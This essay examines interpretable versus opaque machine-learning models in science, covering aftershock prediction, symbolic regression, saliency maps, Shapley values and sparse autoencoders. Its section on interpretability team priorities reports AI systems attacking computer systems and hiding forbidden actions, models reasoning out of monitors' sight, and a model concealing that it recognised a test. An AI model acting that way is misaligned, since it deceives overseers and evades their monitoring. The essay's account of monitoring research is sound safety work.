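Recent comparisons support Rudin for many problems where the data form a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the best average rank, 2.75, just ahead of two opaque methods that combine many decision trees, LightGBM (2.80) and XGBoost (3.20). It adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, and is related to the readable model that Caruana's team fitted to the pneumonia records. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with an average AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080. Making a model very short did lower performance. The paper's own models, which are more compact, scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on average (on a scale of 100).

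Averages can hide large losses on particular problems. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models which add up separate effects do badly when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. *XNNTab* (2025) gives scores for seven datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one, XGBoost scored 0.716 and logistic regression, an older readable method, scored 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.638, but logistic regression scored only 0.224 and a decision tree, also readable, scored 0.448. The paper's own neural network, designed to be interpretable, scored 0.634 on that second dataset, so a scientist who wanted a readable model would have lost very little of XGBoost's score with the new method but a lot with either older one.

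Combinations of decision trees generally beat neural networks on tables, but neural networks have a big advantage with images. According to *From inference to prediction*, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won a 2012 image-labelling competition, the correct label was missing from its network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. A model that added up the effects of individual pixels would do badly, because what one pixel indicates depends on those around it.

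Networks have also replaced simpler methods for finding topics in large collections of text. In biology, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Gambhir and colleagues call it extremely difficult to interpret, although its designers built in the fact that parts of a protein that are close together tend to have related histories of mutation. Nobody has matched AlphaFold with a model simple enough to read. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, for example by having a network compare parts of a new picture with parts of familiar ones. People can then see which parts are being compared, but not how the network computes their similarity.

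### The dispute over earthquake aftershocks

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs a flexible model. A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, which triggers aftershocks. Seismologists have good empirical laws for how their number falls over time, but find it harder to predict where aftershocks will occur. A common measure for predicting this, Coulomb failure stress change, combines the extra force pushing along a fault with the change in how tightly the fault is clamped shut. To calculate it, seismologists usually have to assume which way the faults run.

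In 2018 *Nature* published a deep network that seemed to do far better. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained it on more than 131,000 pairs of mainshocks and aftershocks and tested it on more than 30,000 others. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells 5 kilometres across, as Scientific American described, and the network estimated whether each cell would have an aftershock. Its inputs were the sizes of the six components of the stress change in the cell, and the same six numbers with a minus sign. It had six layers of 50 units and one output unit, which gives

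(12 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13,451 parameters.

The network's AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress. DeVries and colleagues examined what the network had learned and found three simple measures of stress that each accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in its predictions. One was the sum of the sizes of the six stress components.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with logistic regression on one of these measures. They then tried the distance from the cell to the part of the fault that broke and how far the fault slipped on average, neither of which involves a stress calculation.

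| Model | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb failure stress change | none | 0.583 |
| Deep network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

With distance r and slip d in metres, the last model is

log-odds of an aftershock = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d.

Dividing the coefficients by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, turns them into powers of r and d. The odds are then roughly proportional to √d / r, so doubling a cell's distance from the rupture halves its odds, and quadrupling the fault's slip doubles them. Nobody could read such a rule from the deep network's 13,451 parameters. The formula is still a poor guide to any particular cell. Only 5.4 per cent of the cells it marked as likely to have an aftershock had one, and the deep network did no better.

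*Nature* published a version of the criticism, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, in October 2019, with a reply by Brendan Meade, one of the network's authors. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade answered that the success of a simpler approximation was "a core result of our paper". The 2018 paper did report the simple measures, but Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same group had ranked such measures in 2017 and obtained an AUC of about 0.85 with them. The network therefore added no accuracy, and looked impressive mainly because its authors compared it with Coulomb stress. Following Rudin's weaker rule, to report how well interpretable methods do, would have made this obvious.

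Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, had raised a different objection in June 2019. In his reanalysis, *aftershocks issues*, the network scored higher on the test data than on the training data, and he got similar results with 1,500 rows instead of 4.7 million. He suspected data leakage. A higher test score does not prove leakage, since the test earthquakes may have been easier. DeVries and Meade replied that, as earthquake scientists, they had wanted insight into aftershock patterns and had gained it, and *Nature* declined to issue a correction.

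In *Forecasting aftershocks*, Mignan (2019) explains why a deep network was unnecessary. The researchers had treated each cell as a separate case with 12 features, so the network received a table rather than a map. Even a textbook network for recognizing handwritten digits, which takes 784 pixels as input, needs only two hidden layers. Mignan expected deep learning to be more useful for images and recordings of seismic waves.

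Later work largely supports his view. Many seismologists forecast earthquakes with ETAS, a model in which every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby, and larger ones raise it more. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared a nine-parameter version of ETAS with five neural models on Californian data, and none of the five outperformed it. On one dataset, ETAS's daily forecasts of where earthquakes would occur passed a statistical test on 88.3 per cent of days, while two of the neural models passed on 51.1 and 6.1 per cent. The neural models did not use the magnitudes of earlier earthquakes, and some considered as few as 20 past events. ETAS may therefore have done better because it includes more seismological knowledge, not because it is simpler. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) argues for building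 the known seismological laws into a neural network.

Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, instead treats the forecast as a map. Like many image generators, the network, QuakeGen, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Maps of recent earthquakes guide this process, which produces a map of future ones. Zhu tested QuakeGen on 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025 against the United States Geological Survey's public forecasting model. Given the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks, QuakeGen located later ones better. On a measure of improvement over a forecast that spreads earthquakes evenly, QuakeGen scored 3.65 for the first three hours and the official model scored 2.23. After the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan, QuakeGen reproduced a band of aftershocks about 150 kilometres long, while the official model forecast a broad circle.

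A seismologist who refused to use QuakeGen because it is opaque would now lose some accuracy. The loss would be smaller in southern California, where QuakeGen scored 1.66 and ETAS scored 1.49 for forecasts a day ahead. A simple model could also do better if it included the shape of the fault, but seismologists rarely have that information in the first hours after an earthquake. QuakeGen performs poorly on the largest earthquakes because there are so few to train it on. It underestimated the number of aftershocks from the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Kamchatka.

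### Programs that search for formulae

Mignan and Broccardo chose the form of their formula themselves, but in symbolic regression a program searches for the form as well as the numbers. With three variables and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 36 ways to write a formula with one operation, about 31 million with five and about 3 million billion with ten. Many of these are equivalent, but no program can try them all.

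Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's program Eureqa, which they presented in 2009, uses a method based on evolution:

1. It combines building blocks such as +, −, sine and cosine into random formulae.
2. It measures how well each formula fits the data.
3. It drops the worst and makes new ones by altering the survivors or swapping parts between them.
4. It repeats this many times, looking for formulae that are both accurate and short.

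Eureqa rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. To find a conservation law, a program must find a quantity that stays constant, but sin²x + cos²x is constant whatever a pendulum does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore also required a formula to predict how the measured variables change relative to each other. They had to choose what to measure and which building blocks to allow. Lipson told Scientific American that a Eureqa model usually has a dozen parameters, compared with millions in a neural network.

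Later programs search more efficiently. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, first trains a neural network on the data. It uses the network to find simplifications, such as two variables that matter only through their difference, and then splits the problem into easier ones. In a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, AI Feynman found all 100 equations, while earlier software found 71. Scientists can check the resulting formula without understanding the network. Miles Cranmer's PySR evolves several populations of formulae side by side, and some recent systems use a language model to generate candidates.

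Symbolic regression now competes well with other interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 real datasets and found that symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines predicted numerical quantities best. A formula can still mislead, because two formulas that agree on the available data may give very different answers outside the range of that data.

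Zoubin Ghahramani's Automatic Statistician describes data over time by combining simple components, such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle and random noise. It adds components as long as they improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It then writes a report in English that explains each component, rather than giving a single equation. In a long record of solar activity, for example, it picked out the roughly 11-year cycle and the decades around 1700 when activity was unusually low.

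### How much extra work is it?

Rudin readily admits that interpretable models can take more effort. A short list of rules is harder to find than a long one, because the program has to look for the model f that minimises

share of training cases that f gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take too long to be practical. CORELS, the program that found Rudin's arrest rules, uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking them individually, and it found the best one for the Florida data in less than a minute. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that methods designed to produce very compact models take much longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax".

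The time people spend building transparent models may be a bigger burden than the computing. An expert in the subject has to decide what would count as understandable and construct suitable features, and Rudin says that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. Even experts can take a while to find a simple model. Mignan quickly saw that the aftershock problem didn't need a deep network, but he needed more time and Broccardo's help to realise that one unit was enough. Opaque models can also save routine work. Seismologists fit ETAS separately to each region, whereas Zhu trained one network for all of southern California.

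Rudin thinks the effort of building an interpretable model is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. The effort is harder to justify when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot.

### Has worry about opacity slowed anyone down?

The most direct evidence that opacity has kept scientists from using AI is Elizabeth Holm's informal survey, in which most of her colleagues gave it as their main reason for avoiding methods such as deep learning. A larger survey suggests that other obstacles matter more. Richard Van Noorden and Jeffrey Perkel reported in *Nature* in September 2023 that, of more than 1,600 scientists surveyed, 69 per cent thought AI tools could lead to more reliance on recognising patterns without understanding. But those who did not use AI generally said that they had no need for it, or lacked the experience or time to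 look into it.

Publication records are consistent with this. For *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. Since about 2015, the number of deep-learning papers has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every broad area of science. Linear and logistic regression, which are easier to interpret, have made up a shrinking share of machine-learning papers. The decline is clearest in the health, life and social sciences, although the health and social sciences have traditionally valued interpretability.

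The shift is not complete. Logistic regression is still the technique the papers mention most often over the whole period, at 11 per cent, and in some fields, such as economics, regression has roughly held its share. Counting mentions in abstracts can also miss familiar techniques, because authors may stop naming them while continuing to use them. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models, many of which companies keep secret. If opacity seriously hindered adoption, scientists would probably have taken up these models more slowly.

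These figures cannot show how fast neural networks would have spread if nobody had worried about opacity. Some researchers have held back because of it, as the pneumonia team did. By 2015, about 20 years after the original project, Caruana's team had a readable model that ranked patients by risk slightly better than the opaque methods they compared it with. Nobody has estimated how many patients a more accurate model might have helped in those years, or how many the network's hidden errors would have harmed.

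## Do current explanation methods tell scientists the truth?

If scientists have no readable model as accurate as their neural network, they can still try to explain the network after training it. The researchers who used heatmaps to find shortcuts in image classifiers then checked the heatmaps' suggestions by editing images. Without such a check, scientists have to assume that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes.

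A small made-up model is enough to show how the main methods work and why they can disagree. Suppose it scores the risk of pneumonia from a cloudy patch on an X-ray, crackling sounds in the chest and fever, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.6 × min(patch + crackles, 1) + 0.3 × fever.

The patch and the crackles together add at most 0.6 to the score, and either one alone can add the full 0.6. A patient with all three signs at full strength scores 0.9. Even when we know the formula, it isn't obvious how much of that 0.9 is due to the patch.

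### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each part of an image. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman described a basic version in 2013, three years before Vedaldi imagined his breast cancer network for *Nature*. A program puts an image through the trained network and picks one output, such as the score for "dog". It then works backwards through the layers, much as a training program does, but calculates how the score would change with each pixel instead of with each parameter:

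saliency of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

where f is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. The program colours the pixels with the largest values most brightly, and the result often looks like a rough outline of the dog.

These gradients measure only the effect of very small changes. In the pneumonia model, the gradient is 0.3 for fever but zero for the patch and the crackles, because a slightly fainter patch would not change the score. A saliency map would highlight only the fever, although the other two signs contribute 0.6 of the 0.9.

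In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues at Google proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The program starts from a baseline, such as a black image or a patient with no symptoms, and moves in small steps to the real input. It averages each feature's gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature. For the patch, the gradient is 0.6 for the first half of the steps and zero afterwards, which gives 0.3. The crackles and the fever also get 0.3, so the three numbers add up to 0.9.

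The explanation now depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the real image gets a value of zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. In machine learning the features are the players and the prediction is the prize. The method adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one changes the prediction when its turn comes, and takes the average. For feature i, this gives

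φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, the sum covers every group S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The patch adds 0.6 if it comes before the crackles and nothing if it comes after them. Each case happens in half of the orders, so the patch has a Shapley value of 0.3. The crackles have the same value, and so does the fever, which always adds 0.3. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that divides the whole total and has a few other reasonable properties, such as giving nothing to a player who contributes nothing.

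Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea in 2017 in a method called SHAP, which many scientists now use. Each extra feature doubles the number of groups, so the 46 features in the pneumonia records of the 1990s make about 70 trillion groups. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample or use a shortcut that suits a particular type of model. A network also needs a number for every input, so somebody has to decide what to enter for a feature that is meant to be unknown. A common solution is to borrow values from other patients, but this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man.

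People also tend to conclude more from a Shapley value than it shows. Suppose a model predicts a crop's extra yield from the dose of fertiliser, d, as d × (10 − d). At a dose of 8 the extra yield is 16, so fertiliser gets a value of +16 compared with using none. A farmer might conclude that more fertiliser would help, but raising the dose to 9 would reduce the extra yield to 9. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) treats this as one of the most notable criticisms of such methods, and adds that methods designed for a specific question can be more reliable. In this example, the farmer could run the model with a dose of 9.

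### Sparse autoencoders

Saliency maps and Shapley values relate a network's output to its input. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for meaningful features in between. While a network processes an input, the units in each layer produce a list of numbers, the activations. On the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units, because each feature corresponds to a pattern across many units and only a few features are active at once. In symbols,

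x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where x is the list of activations, dⱼ is the pattern (or direction) for feature j, and zⱼ is the strength of that feature, usually zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train a second network, the autoencoder, to turn each x into a much longer list of strengths z and then to rebuild x from that list.
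3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The λ term penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero.
4. For each feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and writes a label.

Early work on small language models found many features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models.

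Cammarata thinks that researchers can study the network's own units instead. He estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of unit responses have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent make no sense yet. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable. He warns that such figures depend on where researchers set the threshold for "one job". A label for a unit is also a guess from examples, like a label for an autoencoder's feature, and somebody still has to test it.

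### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which changed how researchers test explanations. They reasoned that if a saliency map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They took a trained image classifier, replaced its parameters with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which image.

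When the network's upper layers were made random, maps from plain gradients changed a great deal, as they should. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions of the image. But two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. People had found these maps convincing because they showed a crisp bird or dog, but an outline of the bird looks sensible whatever the network is doing.

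A method can pass the checks without being faithful, and failing them may be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that when researchers randomise a network from the top down, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, so even a good map should look somewhat as it did before. They thought the test could mislead researchers who used it to rank methods.

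The problem goes beyond saliency maps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately did not correct for the thousands of comparisons in the standard analysis, it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against alternative explanations.

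### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A more direct check is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing the chosen features, and a large drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and a small drop is better.

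Suppose one explanation of the pneumonia score names only the patch, and another names only the fever.

| Explanation | Score with only this sign | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this sign | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fever | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The patch is a better explanation than fever by sufficiency, because it accounts for more of the score on its own. It is a worse explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it doesn't change the score while the crackles are still there.

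Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three well-known tests. The third is infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change an explanation predicts and the actual change when someone alters the input. In their view, "accurately represents the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement, so they do not conclude that one test is right and the others are faulty. People have to complete the requirement according to what the explanation is for. For example, a doctor who suspects that the patch is a smudge on the X-ray needs comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score would fall without it.

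This choice can affect people outside the laboratory. Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they refuse somebody credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposal to use Shapley values to pick those reasons. They find some of the bank's choices well justified, but the mathematical properties of Shapley values do not determine the others.

Removal tests can also mislead. An X-ray with a grey rectangle over one lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the network needed that lung. Another check tests only whether the attributions add up to the change in output, but methods designed to add up pass it automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

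Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by creating artificial data for which they know the right answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on tables of such data and finds that none is best in all conditions. It therefore advises choosing a method by its measured accuracy instead of its reputation.

### Do autoencoders find a network's real features?

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these lists and gave each design the correct number of features to look for. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, every design accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common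 ones. The best design, TopK, found 43 per cent, though when all the features were equally common it found 99.9 per cent.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Google's Gemma-2-2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. They scored the labels by having one language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, and another use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test was to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

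| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damaging than it looks, because the partly random versions were not all equally random. The closest matches came from a version in which the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the autoencoder accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation and scored about 0.6 for editing, so training does achieve something. The experiment does undermine the use of good scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found a network's own features, since with more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov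 and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) combines two of these methods. It uses SHAP to score 116 autoencoder features for importance, then changes the features inside the network and measures the effect. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their correlation with its direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear model correlated better with direction, at 0.41. A researcher could use the SHAP scores to decide which features to examine first, but not to predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output.

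### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even if all these problems were solved, a perfectly faithful explanation would still describe only the model. Suppose that in some patient records the levels of two proteins, A and B, are always equal. Protein A makes tumours grow, while B merely accompanies it. One laboratory's network predicts growth as 2 × A and another's predicts it as 2 × B. Both are right about every patient, so no test on these data can distinguish the two networks.

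For a patient whose level of both proteins is 4, compared with an average of 1, each network predicts growth of 8, which is 6 more than average. If the laboratories calculate Shapley values by replacing unknown levels with the average, one explanation attributes all 6 to protein A and the other attributes all 6 to protein B. Each explanation is completely faithful to its network, but a company that used the 2 × B network's explanation to develop a drug that blocks B would waste its money.

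Some versions of SHAP fill in an unknown value with whatever the known ones imply. Since B can always be inferred from A, each protein gets 3 in both networks. The equal scores show the scientist that the data cannot separate the proteins, but they also give half the credit to a protein that the network does not use. To find out which protein matters, somebody has to change one without changing the other. Real measurements seldom agree perfectly, but similar cases are probably common because, as Rudin argues, limited data usually fit many different models about equally well (the Rashomon effect).

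Oh and Jin generalize this point. Scientists test whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcome, so scientists cannot learn the mechanism by making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful. They would learn more from a detailed account of a network's circuits than from a heatmap, but only about the network. Gambhir and colleagues describe the same difficulty in physics, where researchers can inspect what a layer of an image network responds to but often struggle to connect it with any physical quantity.

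Oh and Jin distinguish a strong and a weak reading of such explanations. They reject the strong reading, that an explanation shows how something actually works. On the weak reading, it shows how something might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to test. Scientists still need theory or other evidence to decide which of the features a model uses deserve attention, because some are accidents of its training data.

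Nick Oh defended post-hoc explanation in 2024, and his position has changed less than the titles of the two papers suggest. In the 2024 paper, he already accepted that explanations are only approximations. He compared them to the simplifications in other scientific models, which can be useful without being entirely true, and asked that they lead to hypotheses that experiments could refute. He has since become stricter about reliability. In 2024 he drew on Durán's reliabilism to argue that well-tested explanation methods could be legitimate sources of scientific knowledge. Two years later, he and Jin accept reliabilism as a reason to believe a model's predictions, but not to believe that the world works the way the model does.

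Their argument is strongest for purely observational data. If the laboratories also had records of patients who had taken a drug against B, the 2 × B network would wrongly predict that the drug slowed their tumours. Accuracy on experimental data can therefore rule out some mechanisms. Oh and Jin would presumably count those experiments as outside evidence, but scientists should still test a model on cases where somebody has intervened before they explain it.

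### Explanations that experiments confirmed

Explanations of AI models have sometimes led scientists to findings that laboratory experiments confirmed. In 2021 Žiga Avsec and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Genetics* on BPNet, a network that predicts where certain proteins will attach to a DNA sequence. These proteins help keep embryonic stem cells from specialising. Biologists knew the short stretches of DNA that each protein recognises, but not how the arrangement of these stretches affected binding.

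The researchers used a method related to the gradient methods above to calculate how much each letter of DNA contributed to the predictions, then grouped the important stretches into patterns. They also gave the network artificial sequences with varying distances between two patterns. The results suggested that one protein, Nanog, tends to bind at sites spaced about 10.5 letters apart, the length of one turn of the DNA helix, and that some proteins help others to bind without getting equal help in return. To test the second idea, the team used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to change individual letters of DNA in mouse stem cells, and binding changed as the network had predicted.

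Explanations have also helped chemists look for antibiotics. Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained networks on the results, and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, a search program cut away parts of each molecule to find a smaller piece that still had a high score, which is essentially the sufficiency test. These pieces suggested possible new families of antibiotics. The team tested 283 compounds, and one of the families worked against drug-resistant strains and reduced infections in mice. Mathematicians have similarly used gradients to find a relationship between properties of knots, which they then proved.

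In each case the explanation supplied a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from an experiment or a proof. This fits Oh and Jin's weak reading. The successes don't show how often such hypotheses are right, because scientists rarely publish the ones that failed. But a biologist with a list of ten suggestions can test them all, and one correct suggestion may justify the effort of testing the other nine.

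### Should doctors rely on validation instead?

Doctors usually can't run an experiment to check an explanation while they are seeing a patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer doctors a "false hope". A heatmap may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the network responded to, say, cloudy tissue or the outline of the heart. Doctors are likely to assume that the network used whatever they would have used, so the heatmap may make a bad prediction more convincing. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended that doctors rely on thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults in a model.

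Later evidence supports their worry about doctors. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73 per cent of the time. Some of them then saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when these predictions came without an explanation and by 9.1 points when they came with a heatmap. The difference was not statistically significant, so the heatmaps did little, if anything, to protect the clinicians from the biased models.

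The best answer to Ghassemi and colleagues is DeGrave and colleagues' warning that some shortcuts also work on outside data, so a model could pass validation at several hospitals for the wrong reasons. This is a more direct objection than Oh's reply to critics in general, that explanations can have a place in research if scientists test them, which is little help to doctors treating patients. In later work on skin cancer, DeGrave's team altered photographs in ways that changed a classifier's output and asked dermatologists what was different. The classifiers had used patterns of pigment, as dermatologists do, but also the colour balance of the photograph.

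The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people audit a model, and DeGrave's team carried out such an audit. Neither group's work gives a doctor much reason to trust a heatmap for an individual patient. A hospital could reasonably ask for an audit and validation before buying a model, and then show its doctors only the predictions and the record.

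### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities

Auditors of language models face similar questions, but they often need answers before anyone has a full explanation. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from trying to explain networks completely. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Such investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

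The team was also concerned that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that text for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitors may have to read the models' activations directly.

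Researchers have struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they are making more progress in translating its activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

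Nothing in the training directly rewards a faithful description. In principle, the two copies could come to use wording that passes the right information between them but misleads a human reader. Sparse autoencoders also learn by rebuilding activations, and in Korznikov's experiment they could do so fairly well without finding most of the true features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, and report that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic already uses monitors that draw on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

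Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure its progress. Both decisions reflect what a safety team needs. A monitor that misreads some activations can still be useful, because people can investigate whatever it flags. Occasional warnings are less useful to a biologist who wants to know how a network predicts protein binding. The decisions do not prove that a complete explanation of a large network is impossible, and Cammarata thinks the prospects are better than most researchers had feared. But the biologist may have to wait longer for one now that both teams are concentrating on other problems.

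## Can science advance on results that nobody can explain?

Biologists can use a network to make discoveries before they have a complete account of it, as the work on DNA binding and antibiotics showed. A discovery can justify scientists in believing a result, and it can also help them understand something better. These are easy to confuse, but scientists can have one without the other. Anybody can look up the boiling point of ethanol in a reliable table and be justified in believing it without knowing why ethanol boils at that temperature.

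### Opaque models as a source of ideas

In a 2023 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Eamon Duede argued that philosophers had become too pessimistic about neural networks because they paid too little attention to how scientists use them. He relied on a distinction Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that an idea is right. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists believe in the ring because of experiments, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows where the dream came from.

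Duede thinks opacity can be just as harmless in a neural network. If a network predicts new data well, scientists have a reason to pursue one idea before another, which is all the support an idea needs before somebody tests it. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the output itself as the finding or base a serious decision on it. Duede accepts that a good record gives the output some support even then, but he thinks most disciplines require more. He is therefore stricter than the computational reliabilists, although he defends opaque models.

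One of his two examples, the aftershock network, is weak because a formula with two or three parameters predicted aftershocks just as well. His example from pure mathematics is better.

### From a network to a theorem about knots

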